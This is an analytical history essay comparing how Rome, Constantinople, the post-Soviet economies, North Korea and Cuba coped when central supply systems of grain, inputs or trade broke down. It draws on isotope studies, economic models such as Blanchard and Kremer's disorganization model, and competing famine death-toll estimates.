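Bones from Portus give a closer view of what a few people ate. *Living and dying at the Portus Romae* (O'Connell, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2019) compares samples from 28 people buried in a disused port building between the mid-fifth and early sixth centuries with samples from 32 people in a cemetery a kilometer away, who died between the late second and early fifth centuries. Most of the dead in both groups were men whose skeletons show years of heavy labor. The study also uses earlier measurements from Isola Sacra, a cemetery for better-off residents.

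The method relies on the two stable forms of nitrogen in bone collagen. The heavier form becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain, so people who eat a lot of meat or fish have more of it than people who live on plants. Because collagen forms slowly, a sample reflects years of eating.

Until the early fifth century, the laborers' diet looked much like that of the richer people at Isola Sacra. In the later group, average nitrogen values were more than one part per thousand lower. The 57 animal bones the team measured show no similar change, so the people had probably changed their diet. The oxygen in their tooth enamel suggests that all but two grew up locally, so newcomers with foreign habits are unlikely to explain the change. O'Connell and colleagues think the later group ate less animal protein and more plants, including beans and lentils, but they call this only likely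 because they had no usable nitrogen values for the plants.

Other finds from the port changed at about the same time. In a large dump from the mid-fifth century, 57 percent of the storage jars had carried oil, fish sauce and wine from what are now Tunisia and western Libya. Imports are much rarer in sixth-century layers. Bread and macaroni wheat had been the most common wheats, but from the mid-fifth century older types with a tough husk became more common.

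Rome's wheat supply had probably shifted before the Vandals took Carthage. O'Connell and colleagues measured carbon in 60 grains from the second and third centuries and 21 from the late fourth and early fifth, and found that the later grains had probably come from drier fields or a different region. The researchers read this as a move away from North Africa, though they call the evidence equivocal. The shift might also reflect the loss of Egypt's wheat, which grew on well-watered land, to Constantinople.

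In the University of Southampton's *Archaeologists find Roman dockworkers diets reflect decline of the Empire*, O'Connell and the project's director, Simon Keay, said that by the mid-fifth century the outer harbor was silting up and people were burying their dead in the warehouses. Keay thought the Vandal attack of 455 might explain this, but so might falling demand from a city that had already shrunk.

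In *Echoes from the past*, De Angelis, Vaccaro and colleagues studied 14 later burials at the port, one of which dates to between 551 and 706. They found still lower nitrogen values and concluded that this small community fed itself from nearby land. Eight of the 14 were children, and several had tooth defects that point to illness or hunger in early life. Fourteen burials are too few to represent a whole city.

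The dockworkers were also unusual because they earned their living unloading the ships, so when the ships stopped coming they lost wages as well as imported food. A baker or a senator's cook in Rome may have noticed less of a change. A diet of grain and beans is plainer than one with meat and fish, but people can live on it.

### Did the lost grain empty the city?

In a conference paper that preceded *The Roman Grain Supply, 442-455* (2012), Linn argued that losing African tax grain had little effect on Rome. He found no riots like those in earlier shortages, no sign of rationing, and no law sending other grain to the city. An emperor would hardly have let Rome starve without reacting.

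There is some evidence of food shortages, though. In March 440, five months after Carthage fell, Valentinian invited Greek shopkeepers back to Rome, perhaps because he was worried about food supplies. A law of early 451 mentions a terrible famine across Italy in which parents sold their children. The law does not attribute the famine to the Vandals, and a bad harvest would explain it, but Africa might once have sent grain to help. In 456, a year after the final break, there was famine in Rome itself. According to the chronicler John of Antioch, the people blamed the new emperor, Avitus, and made him send away his Gothic troops. Linn's argument is therefore much stronger for the years from 442 to 455 than for the years after.

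In those earlier years Rome could buy the African grain it had once collected as tax. African pottery kept reaching other parts of the Mediterranean under Vandal rule, and World History Encyclopedia suggests that the conquest opened African grain to more markets. Rome could have afforded the grain for a time. A law of 445 priced wheat for troops in Africa at 40 modii to the solidus, the standard gold coin. At that price, full rations for 140,000 people would have cost 210,000 solidi a year, or about 2,900 pounds of gold, plus shipping. Salzman puts a wealthy senator's yearly income at about 4,000 pounds of gold.

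But the government had also lost Africa's taxes, and many senators had lost their African rents. In 444 Valentinian's government admitted that its revenue could not feed and clothe the army, and it introduced a sales tax. Linn thought the army was by then too small to need much imported grain. Professor Humphreys, a commentator at the conference, objected that Linn had picked low figures for the army's size. Either way, soldiers also needed pay, and the state had less money for it. The government could not protect Rome in 455, and a huge eastern expedition failed to retake Carthage in 468.

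Lost revenue probably did more harm to the city than lost grain. Rome had never made much that other places wanted. It was large because it received taxes and rents from the provinces, and hundreds of thousands of people lived by building, cooking and carrying for those who received that income. When the income shrank, there was less work, and people had less reason to stay even when bread was for sale. This would produce a long decline with occasional famines, which fits the evidence better than mass starvation in the 440s.

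It also fits the recovery after the second sack. In *Rome after the 455 Vandal Occupation* (2021), Salzman finds that the city's government was working again within a decade. Officials could return to their posts, but the city they administered was much poorer.

### Constantinople loses Egypt

Constantinople suffered a similar loss about two centuries later. The city had begun a bread dole of 80,000 rations in 332. A law of Justinian from around 539 set Egypt's yearly shipment at eight million units, probably artabas of about 30 kilograms. That would be 240,000 tonnes, enough for nearly a million people. The city had perhaps half that many, so some of the grain must have fed people elsewhere, unless the unit was smaller.

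In 618, as the Persians were invading Egypt, the government in Constantinople began charging for the bread it had been giving away. A few months later it stopped the dole. People evidently went on buying bread, because in 626 a crowd protested when an official tried to raise the price of a loaf from three copper coins to eight. He lost his post and the price came down. The same summer the city held out against a siege by the Avars and Persians. The Byzantines recovered Egypt in 629 but lost it to the Arabs in the early 640s, and the dole never returned.

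By the eighth century Constantinople may have had only 40,000 to 70,000 people. The Avars had cut its main aqueduct in 626, and it stayed broken for 140 years. A city of half a million could hardly have managed without it. Besides losing Egypt and its grain, the empire had lost Syria, and plague had struck repeatedly since 542. As in Rome, the city lost its grain and its tax base together, so we can't cleanly separate their effects. Constantinople still had an emperor, strong walls and a navy, and could draw grain from Thrace, the Black Sea and Asia Minor. It remained a capital and eventually grew again.

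The four measures show why a few months without grain in 409–410 did more immediate damage than the permanent loss of Africa's tax. The dependence share for 442 is based on the assumption that everyone on the pork dole also received the old grain ration.

| | Rome, 409–410 | Rome after 442 | Constantinople after 618 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence share | Nearly all grain came through the port | Dole supplied roughly 40 to 65 percent | Probably most grain came from Egypt |
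| Substitutes | Almost none while Alaric held the port | African grain for sale, Sicily, southern Italy | Thrace, the Black Sea, Asia Minor |
| Buffer | Short, because Alaric had the granaries | Months at most, but deliveries shrank over years | Unknown |
| Restart | After the Senate gave in | No return of African tax grain under the western emperors | None |

In the 440s Rome's stores were probably no larger than in 409, but merchants and officials had time to find other grain, and nobody was blocking the port. After 455 they had less money to buy grain and had to get it past a hostile fleet.

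Rome had a grain dole again, on a small scale. Theoderic, the Gothic king who ruled Italy from 493, gave the people of the city 120,000 modii of grain a year, possibly on top of other, unrecorded distributions. This grain alone came to about 800 tonnes, enough for 2,000 rations of the old size, compared with the 200,000 Augustus had supplied.

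## Why did production fall when Soviet central planning ended?

In 1991 the government in Moscow lost the power to give orders to its factories, much as Rome lost its African tax grain when it could no longer order anyone in Carthage to send it. The factories still had their machines and engineers. Yet *Are Command Economies Unstable?* (Harrison, 2003) reports that GDP per head, the value of what a country produces divided by its population, fell by about 40 percent between 1989 and 1992.

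Elman Service described chiefs who moved goods among specialized communities. Soviet planners fit that description better than any Mycenaean palace did, but much of what they moved was steel, machine parts and chemicals going from one factory to another. When the planners stopped moving these goods, industry suffered first, and the effects reached households mainly through wages and prices.

### How the planners matched factories

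Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, had to balance supply and demand for thousands of goods every year. *Material Balances* explains that Gosplan's staff listed each good's sources and users, then adjusted the figures until supply matched demand. They ranked goods by priority and sent preliminary targets, called control figures, down the hierarchy. In 1973 Gosplan balanced 1,943 important items that made up 70 percent of industrial production, according to P2P Foundation's *Material Balance Planning in the Central Planning System of the Soviet Union*. Gossnab, the state supply committee, and the industrial ministries then told each factory who would supply it and whom it had to supply.

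Suppose an economy makes only steel, bearings and tractors, and its planners want 1,000 tractors. Each tractor takes 4 tons of steel and 20 bearings, and every 100 bearings take a ton of steel, so they need 20,000 bearings and 4,200 tons of steel. But the steelworks wears out one bearing for every 10 tons it rolls, so they need another 420 bearings, which take another 4.2 tons of steel, and so on. These corrections soon become too small to matter when there are only three products, but planners with thousands of products could not trace every effect of a single change, as Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) points out.

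The planners must also decide who ships to whom. Steel goes to the bearing and tractor plants, and bearings go to the steel and tractor plants, which makes four kinds of delivery. If there are three plants for each product and every plant buys from all three suppliers of each input, the planners have 36 links to arrange and check. If they assign each buyer a single supplier for each input, they have 12. If they build one large plant for each product, they have four. Busy planners had good reason to prefer the last two arrangements, which leave every factory with one supplier for each input.

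Economists disagree about how often the Soviet Union had just one producer of a good. *The Myth of Monopoly* (Brown, Ickes and Ryterman, 1994) used the 1989 Soviet census of industry and found that very large firms were more common in the United States than in Russia. But even when a country has many producers of a good, a factory may be able to use only one of them. *Does Market Structure Matter?* (Brown and Brown) found signs that Russian firms drew much of their market power from regional markets. Factories also knew little about suppliers outside the plan. *Lecture Note on Disorganization* (Ickes, 2003) describes a factory director in Voronezh who searched all of Russia for months for a supplier of one input, then learned at a party that there was one across the street.

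Deliveries had been unreliable even under the plan, and some factories protected themselves by making things they should have been able to buy. One industrial firm raised pigs to be sure of feeding its workers. A director who was missing an engine part could ask a friend in the ministry to pressure the only supplier. After 1991, the friend could no longer make the supplier deliver the part it still had.

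### When one refusal stops production

Blanchard and Kremer (1997), in *Disorganization*, modeled what happens when suppliers become free to refuse to deliver. In their model, a state firm needs n inputs, each from a different supplier. The firm produces n units of output, each worth 1, if every supplier delivers, and nothing if one refuses.

Each supplier also has an outside option, such as selling to a foreign buyer or making a simpler product from the same material. The values of these options are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, C. The firm knows this range but not the value of any particular supplier's option. It offers every supplier the same price, p, and each supplier either accepts it or takes the outside option.

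A supplier accepts with probability p/C, so all n accept with probability (p/C)ⁿ. If they do, the firm makes a profit of n(1 − p). A higher price makes delivery more likely but leaves less profit, and the best compromise is n/(n + 1). The firm never needs to pay more than C, however, since every supplier would accept that. When C is above n/(n + 1), the result is:

Chance of production = (n / ((n + 1) × C))ⁿ

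When C is lower, production is certain.

Suppose C is 1.2. The average outside offer is then 0.6, below the 1 that each input is worth inside the firm. A firm with two suppliers offers each of them 0.67. Each has a 56 percent chance of accepting, and the chance that both accept is 31 percent. A firm with ten suppliers offers each of them 0.91. Each has a 76 percent chance of accepting, but the chance that all ten accept is 6 percent.

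The table gives the results for several values of C. Total output includes what the suppliers produce on their own when the firm stops, and it is 100 when the firm always produces.

| Best possible outside offer (C) | Chance of production, 2 suppliers | Chance of production, 10 suppliers | Total output, 2 suppliers | Total output, 10 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
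| 0.9 | 55% | 100% | 82 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 44% | 39% | 80 | 71 |
| 1.2 | 31% | 6% | 81 | 63 |

The firm with ten suppliers keeps going longer because it offers a higher price, but its output then falls much further. Most of this loss is waste, because when C is 1.2, ten inputs are almost never worth more outside the firm than inside it. The firm could keep going by paying extra to the few suppliers with good offers, but the others would claim to have good offers too. As offers improve further, total output recovers because the suppliers' own ventures become more valuable. With four suppliers, it doesn't return to its old level until C is about 2.

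Blanchard and Kremer also modeled a chain in which each firm processes a good and sells it to the next. Each firm has to finish its work before it bargains over the price, and only the next firm in the chain can use the half-finished good. If every pair splits the gains equally, the last firm before the final producer gets half the value of the finished good, the one before it gets a quarter, and so on. With n steps, the supplier of the raw material will leave for any offer above (1/2)ⁿ of the finished good's value, which is a quarter with two steps and about a thousandth with ten.

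A firm can lose most of its output just because its workers fear that others will leave. In a third example, key workers must decide whether to stay before they know what their colleagues will do. If anyone leaves, output per worker drops to a fifth. When outside jobs pay at most 1.01 times what workers earn if everyone stays, a firm with two key workers keeps 92 percent of its output on average, while a firm with three keeps 21 percent because each worker has more colleagues who might leave.

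Western firms also depend on specialized suppliers, but they can usually find another supplier, sign a contract that a court will enforce, or pay cash on delivery. Firms and their suppliers also expect to do business with each other again. In the former Soviet Union, courts were weak and many firms were close to bankruptcy. A supplier had little reason to protect its relationship with a customer that might not exist in two years.

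### Did complex goods fall further?

If the model is right, output should have fallen most for goods that need many different inputs. Blanchard and Kremer tested this with figures for 159 goods in seven former Soviet republics, Albania and Macedonia. Most of the figures cover 1992 to 1994. Not every country reported every good, so they had about 310 observations. Output fell by an average of 46 percent across these.

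The complexity index is calculated from a 1990 table of what each Russian industry bought from the others. An industry's score is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each input's share of its purchases. An industry with a single input scores 0, one that uses two inputs equally scores 0.5, and one that uses many in equal amounts scores close to 1. Bread scored 0.34 and medical equipment 0.94.

Output fell further for more complex goods. An increase in complexity of one standard deviation (0.16) was associated with an extra fall of about 3 percent after controlling for whether a good was durable, and 5 to 8 percent without that control. The control matters because people put off buying durable goods in any recession. The estimates imply that output of medical equipment fell 13 to 34 percentage points further than output of bread, depending on the version of the analysis.

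This supports the model, but the index is crude. It rates logging as more complex than railway equipment, and it counts the industries a factory bought from without measuring how hard the suppliers were to replace. Cotton goods scored only 0.19 because they are made mostly from one input, but a Russian mill whose raw cotton came from Central Asia could still be highly vulnerable. Such errors may hide part of the effect. Even so, complexity explains differences between goods much better than it explains why output of the average good nearly halved.

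Surveys of firms give more direct evidence. The table shows how many industrial firms said shortages of materials limited their production. The Russian figures come from a separate survey.

| Country | Years | Firms reporting shortages |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1993–1996 | 3–6% |
| Czech Republic | 1993–1996 | 3–9% |
| Hungary | 1992–1996 | 6–11% |
| Latvia | 1993–1996 | 21–32% |
| Lithuania | 1993–1996 | 13–43% |
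| Russia | 1992–1995 | 19–46% |

Poland had shortages too, but they eased quickly. In October 1989, 62 percent of firms there said shortages of supplies or labor limited production. By April 1990, three months after the government freed most prices and opened the country to imports, only 10 percent did. Blanchard and Kremer suggest that Central European factories were less specialized than those in many Soviet republics and closer to Western suppliers, though they call this speculation.

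The Russian firms also reported other problems. By 1993, 62 percent complained of a lack of money and 41 percent of weak demand, compared with 23 percent that lacked materials. Ickes doubts that suppliers were leaving for better offers. He argues that most firms kept the partners they knew and struggled to find customers who would pay enough to cover their costs. Lack of money is also part of Blanchard and Kremer's explanation, since a firm that can't pay on delivery has trouble getting supplies. But their model fits 1992 better than 1995.

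*Extending the economics of disorganization* (2001) repeated the test for Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Output of goods with longer and more complex domestic supply chains again fell further. When the study also included the complexity of trade with other former Soviet republics and with the rest of the world, the complexity of trade with the rest of the world became the significant factor. The study concluded that the end of the Soviet-led trade bloc, and the need to pay in dollars or other hard currency, mattered at least as much as the loss of domestic links.

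This result is compatible with the basic mechanism, because losing a foreign supplier of a vital part can stop a factory just as losing a domestic one can. But it suggests that reviving Gosplan at home would not have solved the problem. In Kyrgyzstan, by contrast, firms reported many shortages in 1993, but industries that imported more of their materials reported no more shortages than other industries.

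In *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, Harrison (2002) used two simple tests to check whether small republics that depended heavily on trade lost more output than Russia, and whether Russian industries that make highly processed goods lost more than mines and oil fields. Both patterns appeared, but they were almost always too weak to rule out chance. With only 15 republics and 17 industries, though, he could have missed a real effect.

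The clothing and textile industries don't fit the model well either. According to Åslund's *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (2001), Russian light industry, which includes both, shrank by 84 percent between 1991 and 1996. Civilian machine-building, whose products are more complex, shrank by 57 percent. Many Russians probably stopped buying Soviet-style clothes as soon as they could get imported ones.

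The conflict that began in Ukraine in 2014 gives cleaner evidence that losing particular trading partners can cut production. Korovkin, Makarin and Miyauchi (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruption and Reorganization*, used records of railway shipments between Ukrainian firms before and during the conflict. Firms that had traded with the conflict areas cut their output substantially. But firms also moved their business to partners less exposed to the fighting. This was much harder in 1992, when many firms knew of no other partner.

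### Prices and punishment

The economists Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny offered a rival explanation for the shortages, arguing that partial reform diverted supplies to the wrong users. If a tractor factory may pay only the official price for steel while a private dealer may pay more, the steelworks sells to the dealer, even if the steel would be worth more in tractors. In 1991, when Russia still controlled most prices, 82 percent of its industrial firms reported shortages of materials. The government freed most prices in January 1992, and the share fell to 46 percent that year and 23 percent in 1993, so price controls had probably caused many of the shortages. Blanchard and Kremer reply that the remaining ones lasted for years after the controls had gone.

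In Harrison's model, a dictator pays for inspectors to check what factories produce, for rewards and for punishments. These costs rise as the economy becomes more complicated. A reputation for brutality can frighten people into obeying without actual punishment, but only while nobody tests it. In the summer of 1989 Soviet workers went on strike for higher pay, and the government made concessions instead of punishing them. Managers and workers elsewhere could see that disobedience had become safe.

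The timing supports him, because output per head still grew slightly in 1989 and began to collapse in 1990, before the Soviet Union broke up and the government withdrew subsidies from industry. Blanchard and Kremer agree that weaker coercion was half of the problem, since better outside offers do no harm while the state can still force suppliers to deliver. Weaker coercion allowed suppliers to refuse, and the model of disorganization explains why their refusals should have damaged some goods more than others.

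In China, by contrast, output rose as private business grew while the government kept political control and delivery quotas for state factories. This suggests that planners can give up some control without a collapse if they keep the power to enforce essential deliveries. But China had also spread its industry over many small factories with simpler products, so fewer factories relied on a single supplier.

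### How large was the fall?

Åslund argues that official statistics greatly exaggerate the fall in production. Soviet managers had inflated their output figures to earn bonuses. After 1991 private firms hid output to avoid taxes, and statisticians missed many new businesses. Estimates based on electricity use put the unofficial share of Russia's economy at 12 percent in 1989 and 42 percent in 1995.

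He also objects to counting goods that nobody wanted. Soviet fishermen caught good fresh fish, and factories turned it into canned fish that was often inedible. The statistics recorded this as an increase in value. When such a factory closed, GDP fell although consumers had lost nothing. His corrections change the result for Russia a great deal:

| How output is measured | Russian output in 1995, as a share of 1991 |
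|---|---|
| Official GDP | 65% |
| With the unofficial economy added | 86% |
| With unsalable goods also removed from the 1991 figure | 94% |

Estimates of output should include the unofficial economy, but this method assumes that electricity use rises and falls with output. A factory waiting for parts still uses electricity for heat and light while producing little, so the estimates may be too high.

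The correction for unsalable goods is weaker. Åslund used the decline in industry's share of the economy to measure how much useless production had ended. But industry's share would also decline if factories stopped because they couldn't get parts, and his method would count their lost output as waste.

Åslund's estimate also depends on starting in 1991, which he chose because he wanted to measure what happened after communism. That leaves out the years when the command system was already failing. With the unofficial economy included, Russian output in 1995 was 74 percent of its 1989 level. This loss of about a quarter is probably closer to the truth than either the official 40 percent or the 6 percent left after all his corrections.

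### What households lived on

Output can fall without causing equal hardship. Åslund estimates that the Soviet Union spent about a quarter of its GDP on the military in the late 1980s, and Russia's reformers quickly cut this to about 3 percent. Closing a tank factory lowers GDP and takes away its workers' wages, but does not reduce anyone else's supply of food. People also stopped hoarding once they no longer had to stock up whenever a shop had something to sell, which explains some of the apparent fall in consumption.

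Many people did become poor. Harrison reports that in the mid-1990s nearly 60 million Russians, two-fifths of the population, lived below the official poverty line, compared with 2 percent in the late 1980s. Russian men's life expectancy dropped from 64.4 years in 1989 to 57.3 in 1994. Åslund points out that infant mortality fell in most of the region, and he attributes the men's deaths mainly to psychological shock, with cheap vodka as a contributing cause. Widespread hunger would probably have killed more infants too, so it is unlikely to explain the men's deaths, but the collapse was still responsible when men drank themselves to death after losing their jobs.

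Food was easier to replace than machinery. Bread, dairy products and meat all scored below 0.6 on the complexity index, so there were fewer inputs whose absence could stop production. Families could also grow their own food. Many city households had garden plots outside town, and rural families had larger ones and often kept animals. By the mid-1990s, households grew most of Russia's potatoes and vegetables.

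A city family of four could grow enough potatoes on its plot to feed itself for roughly a seventh of the year. Suppose it planted 600 square meters, a common plot size, entirely with potatoes and harvested 10 tons per hectare. The resulting 600 kilograms would contain about 460,000 calories, enough to feed the family for 52 days at 2,200 calories per person per day. The family still needed money for bread, oil and meat, but it could manage better when an employer paid wages two months late. A pensioner who had no plot and was too frail to dig did not have this protection.

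Barter filled some of the other gaps. Factories without cash paid suppliers, and sometimes workers, in their own products. A worker paid in saucepans could trade them for flour or meat, or sell them at the roadside. Barter was slow, but it kept goods moving when money was scarce.

### Stocks and restart

Factories depended on the state for a much larger share of what they needed than families did. Nearly every large factory got its inputs through Gosplan, Gossnab or a ministry. Households relied on the state for jobs and most services, but many got some of their food from outside the state system.

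Socialist factories also had large stocks. In the mid-1980s Poland added materials worth 7 percent of its GDP to its inventories each year. But a factory can run only until its scarcest input is gone, so a tractor plant with a year's supply of steel and five days' supply of bearings can run for only five days. Hoarding could also make shortages worse elsewhere, because one factory might be storing bearings that another needed. A family's potatoes, by contrast, could last through the winter, and the family could plant more in spring.

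Substitutes existed for many inputs, but factories had to find and pay for them. Foreign suppliers wanted hard currency, and new domestic firms took years to build. New borders could also turn a factory's existing supplier into a foreign one. *Economic (Dis)Integration Matters* argues that economists have neglected the breakup of the region's shared economic space as a cause of the collapse, although its author calls the evidence fragmentary.

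Central planning was never restored, so recovery meant building markets to replace it. Poland's economy was growing again after two years. Russia's official GDP did not reach its lowest point until 1998, and Ukraine's until 1999, though counting unrecorded business would probably date the recovery somewhat earlier. In a survey reported in 1999, 48 percent of Russians favored a return to state planning and distribution. Harrison doubts that any government could have restored it. Factory managers had learned that they could disobey, and new planners would have had to watch them more closely and punish them more harshly than the old ones did to make their orders believable.

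## What happens when the center survives but has little to hand out?

Unlike Soviet planners, the governments of North Korea and Cuba kept the power to give orders, but around 1991 they lost the Soviet trade that had supplied much of their fuel, fertilizer and food. Both governments rationed food. In North Korea, hundreds of thousands of people died in a famine. Cuba had no famine, but people lost weight and tens of thousands fell ill.

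### North Korea's ration system

North Korea began rationing food in 1946, at first only for employees of state companies. According to North Korean Economy Watch's *North Korea's antique food rationing*, people could also buy grain from private traders until the government outlawed the trade in December 1957. After that, townspeople got their grain from the Public Distribution System (PDS). *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) reports that a warehouse in each of more than 200 counties and urban districts supplied local distribution centers, where families collected their rations every two weeks. Each center served 1,500 to 3,000 families.

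The size of a ration depended on work and age. At the start of the 1990s the official daily amount was 800 grams of grain for a heavy laborer, 600 for an ordinary worker, 400 for a primary school pupil and 300 for an old person. Politics affected rations indirectly, because the government sorted families by background into "core," "wavering" and "hostile" classes, which influenced where they could work and live. Core families had the best chance of living in Pyongyang, the capital, where rations contained more rice and less corn.

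Between 60 and 70 percent of North Koreans depended on the Public Distribution System (PDS) for food. Most of the rest worked on cooperative farms, which set aside a year's grain for their members after the October harvest. In 1992 a kilogram of rice cost 0.08 won through the PDS. On the market it cost 25 won, about a third of a month's wages. Townspeople could buy rice there, but hardly anyone could afford to live on it.

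The ban on private trade protected the state's supply, because farmers would have sold their grain to anyone who paid more than the low official price. Rations also gave the government power over people, since merchants had to join a cooperative or find another job to keep receiving them. The government restricted travel too, so a hungry family could not legally go where there was more food.

### Lost fuel, smaller rations

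North Korea is cold and mountainous, with little good farmland. Its government still wanted the country to feed itself, so farmers used unusually large amounts of fertilizer, pesticide and electricity to grow enough food. The country grew most of its own grain, but its fertilizer plants needed imported oil or chemicals made from oil.

In 1990 the Soviet Union began to demand that North Korea pay world prices in foreign currency. By 1993 North Korea's imports from Russia were a tenth of their late-1980s level. China made up part of the loss, but soon wanted cash as well. In 1994 its maize exports to North Korea fell by 80 percent. Lee (2005), in *The DPRK Famine of 1994-2000*, attributes the fall to cold weather in China and a quarrel over North Korea's approaches to Taiwan.

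Farms needed about 700,000 tons of fertilizer nutrients a year, but supplies fell steadily in the early 1990s. Even after a partial recovery, farms had only 210,000 tons in 2000. The grain harvest shrank by more than 15 percent between 1990 and 1994, according to the estimates that Haggard and Noland find most plausible.

The government had been cutting rations for decades. According to Lee, an office worker's daily ration fell from 700 grams in 1955 to 608 in 1973, 547 in 1987 and 492 in 1992. In 1991 the government also started a campaign to persuade people to eat only two meals a day.

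Great floods followed in July and August 1995, and the government blamed the famine on them and appealed openly for foreign aid. But when a South Korean Buddhist charity asked refugees in China when their regular rations had stopped, 64 percent of those who gave a date said 1994 or earlier. This suggests that the system had already failed in some places before the floods destroyed crops, stored grain and farmland. Most of these refugees came from the hard-hit northeast, so the figure doesn't describe the whole country.

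The government tried to keep the towns supplied by taking more grain from farmers. After the 1995 harvest it cut each farmer's yearly grain allowance from 167 kilograms to 107. In December 1996 a United Nations team found that half the maize crop, more than a million tons, had disappeared. The team thought hungry people had eaten it before the harvest. Haggard and Noland suspect that farmers had also hidden some in case of further cuts. The smaller allowance probably reduced the amount of grain the government collected.

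### Who lost their rations first

Cold weather ruined much of the harvest in northeastern North Korea in 1993, while the main grain regions did well. The northeastern provinces of North and South Hamgyong grew about 165 kilograms of grain per person, less than the average ration of 179. They needed grain from elsewhere just as Chinese maize stopped arriving. Lee reports that in 1994 the government suspended the public distribution system (PDS) in four northern provinces, including these two, and prohibited food shipments to them.

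According to official figures, the country's total grain supply fell by only 2 to 6 percent that year. Yet the official death rate rose from 5.5 to 6.8 per thousand people, probably because a few provinces bore most of the shortage.

Natsios (1999), in *The Politics of Famine in North Korea*, described the government's treatment of the northeast as triage. Haggard and Noland regard much of the evidence for this as circumstantial, since transport was breaking down and the government may have had little grain to send. They give more weight to the government's handling of foreign aid. It allowed no direct shipments to the northeast until 1997, and in 1997 and 1998 only 18 percent of the World Food Programme's aid went to eastern ports, although about a third of the population lived in the east.

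Workers in the northeast's industrial cities were particularly badly off because their steelworks, chemical plants and fertilizer factories stood idle without fuel, and they had no land to farm. But relying heavily on the PDS did not always mean going hungry, because a person's priority for supplies could matter as much. In Pyongyang 92 percent of people relied on the PDS, more than in any other province, yet they were better protected than most. In November 1997 they received 9.9 kilograms of grain each, while people in Kangwon, on the southeast coast, received 5.6. From April to August 1998 even Pyongyang's official ration was zero, but officials and soldiers had other ways to get food.

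Farmers probably did better than townspeople on the whole, because they had grain at home and could grow more, but the evidence is not clear-cut. In one refugee survey, 24 percent of family members who farmed had died, compared with 18 percent of manual workers and 46 percent of people listed as jobless. The survey covered only 296 farmers, and the jobless probably included many old people.

### How many people died?

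| Source | Years | Estimated loss | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natsios | 1994–1998 | 2–3 million deaths | Accounts of people who had left |
| Goodkind and West | 1995–2000 | 605,000–1.04 million deaths | China's earlier famine, child malnutrition |
| Lee | 1994–2000 | 580,000–1.1 million people | 1993 census, official population for 2000, child malnutrition |
| Haggard and Noland | Mid-1990s | 600,000–1 million deaths | Review of earlier studies |
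| Jeon and colleagues | 1995–2000 | 490,000–574,000 deaths | Censuses of 1993 and 2008 |
| Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek | 1990s | 240,000–420,000 deaths | The same censuses |

The highest estimates of the death toll come from applying refugees' experiences to the whole country. Refugees were unusually badly off even for the northeast. They reported rations of about 30 grams a day in late 1997, when official figures for townspeople in the Hamgyong provinces were above 210. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University used refugee interviews to estimate that 12 percent of people in North Hamgyong had died. Haggard and Noland applied that rate to the 18 million North Koreans who had no special protection and got just over 2 million deaths, which they treat as an upper limit. A higher total would mean the rest of the country fared worse than one of its worst provinces.

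In *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, Goodkind and West (2001) added the rise in death rates during China's 1958–1961 famine to North Korea's normal death rate. For their lower figure, they adjusted the result to fit a survey of malnourished children. Lee objects that China's famine was shorter and mainly rural. He projected the 1993 census forward to 2000 as if there had been no famine, then compared the result with the official population. The gap was 580,000 to 690,000 people, but it includes births lost to falling birth rates as well as deaths. His higher figure comes from the usual relationship between child malnutrition and death rates in Asia.

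A second census, in 2008, allowed a better check. In *A Study on the Population Structure of Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, Jeon, Kim and Park (2015) projected the population to 1998, forward from the 1993 census and back from the 2008 one. The two totals did not match, so they lowered their assumed life expectancy for the famine years until the totals agreed. Their lower estimate of excess deaths assumes that, without the famine, death rates would have stayed at 1993 levels. The higher one assumes that death rates would have kept falling.

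Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek estimated a lower toll by assuming that life expectancy had fully recovered by 2000. Jeon and colleagues object that life expectancy would then have had to fall again by 2008 for no known reason. This is a good objection, and a later study by Goodkind and others also estimated 500,000 to 600,000 deaths. The most likely toll seems to be somewhat more than half a million, or about one North Korean in 40. But this estimate depends on censuses by a secretive government, and a count that starts in 1995 misses the deaths of 1994.

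### Markets take over

As rations stopped, people foraged, stripped their idle factories of things to sell, and traded across the Chinese border. Farmers sold grain they had kept from the state, and local officials and army units traded too. Some foreign aid also ended up for sale. These sales took food from the people it was meant for, but Haggard and Noland point out that they may have lowered prices for everyone else.

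The government allowed some of this. According to Lee, it let factory workers farm small plots from 1987. In early 1995 it effectively lifted the limits on farmers' private plots and let local governments and state firms trade food. But in January 1996 it announced that it would execute people who stole food or animals, and that rations would stop until May.

The most important relaxations came after rations had failed in the northeast. By then private grain trading had been illegal for almost forty years, so there must have been few merchants with stocks, trucks or savings. A ban on substitutes can therefore do harm even after a government lifts it. The surviving state also kept claiming grain and policing travel when it could no longer feed people, whereas no palace official remained to tax Messenia's farmers after the fire at Pylos.

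The new markets helped people who had foreign currency or something to sell, but left others unable to afford food. The ration never fully recovered, and it stayed below 450 grams a day in every month from 2000 to May 2004. HRNK's *Is There a Famine in North Korea* (2025) finds that food shortages are severe again and that the government still restricts access to food and controls its distribution where it can.

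### Cuba's Special Period

Cuba's government called its crisis the "Special Period." *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*, a Cuban health study, reports that foreign trade fell by 80 percent in a country that had imported about half its food. By 1992, GDP was about 35 percent lower than in 1989, according to *Cuban epidemic neuropathy*, a review of an illness that spread during the crisis. The United States also tightened its embargo in 1992.

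*Impact of Energy Intake, Physical Activity, and Population-wide Weight Loss* reports that average food intake fell from 2,899 calories a day to 1,863. *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans* dates the fall to between 1988 and 1993 and attributes the figures to surveys in two Cuban cities, Havana and Cienfuegos.

The real fall was probably smaller. Cubans lost only about 4 or 5 kilograms on average, even though many now walked or cycled to work. An adult who suddenly ate 1,000 fewer calories a day would lose that much in about five weeks, but the crisis lasted for years. Either people had wasted much of the food counted in 1988, or they were finding food that the surveys missed.

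Cuban households kept their ration books, which entitled them to small amounts of cheap basic food. The rations shrank, but the government kept distributing them across the country and gave women and children priority for scarce goods. People in Havana planted vegetables on vacant lots with the government's encouragement. In 1994 the government also let farmers sell surplus produce at market prices, though it had closed earlier farmers' markets in 1986.

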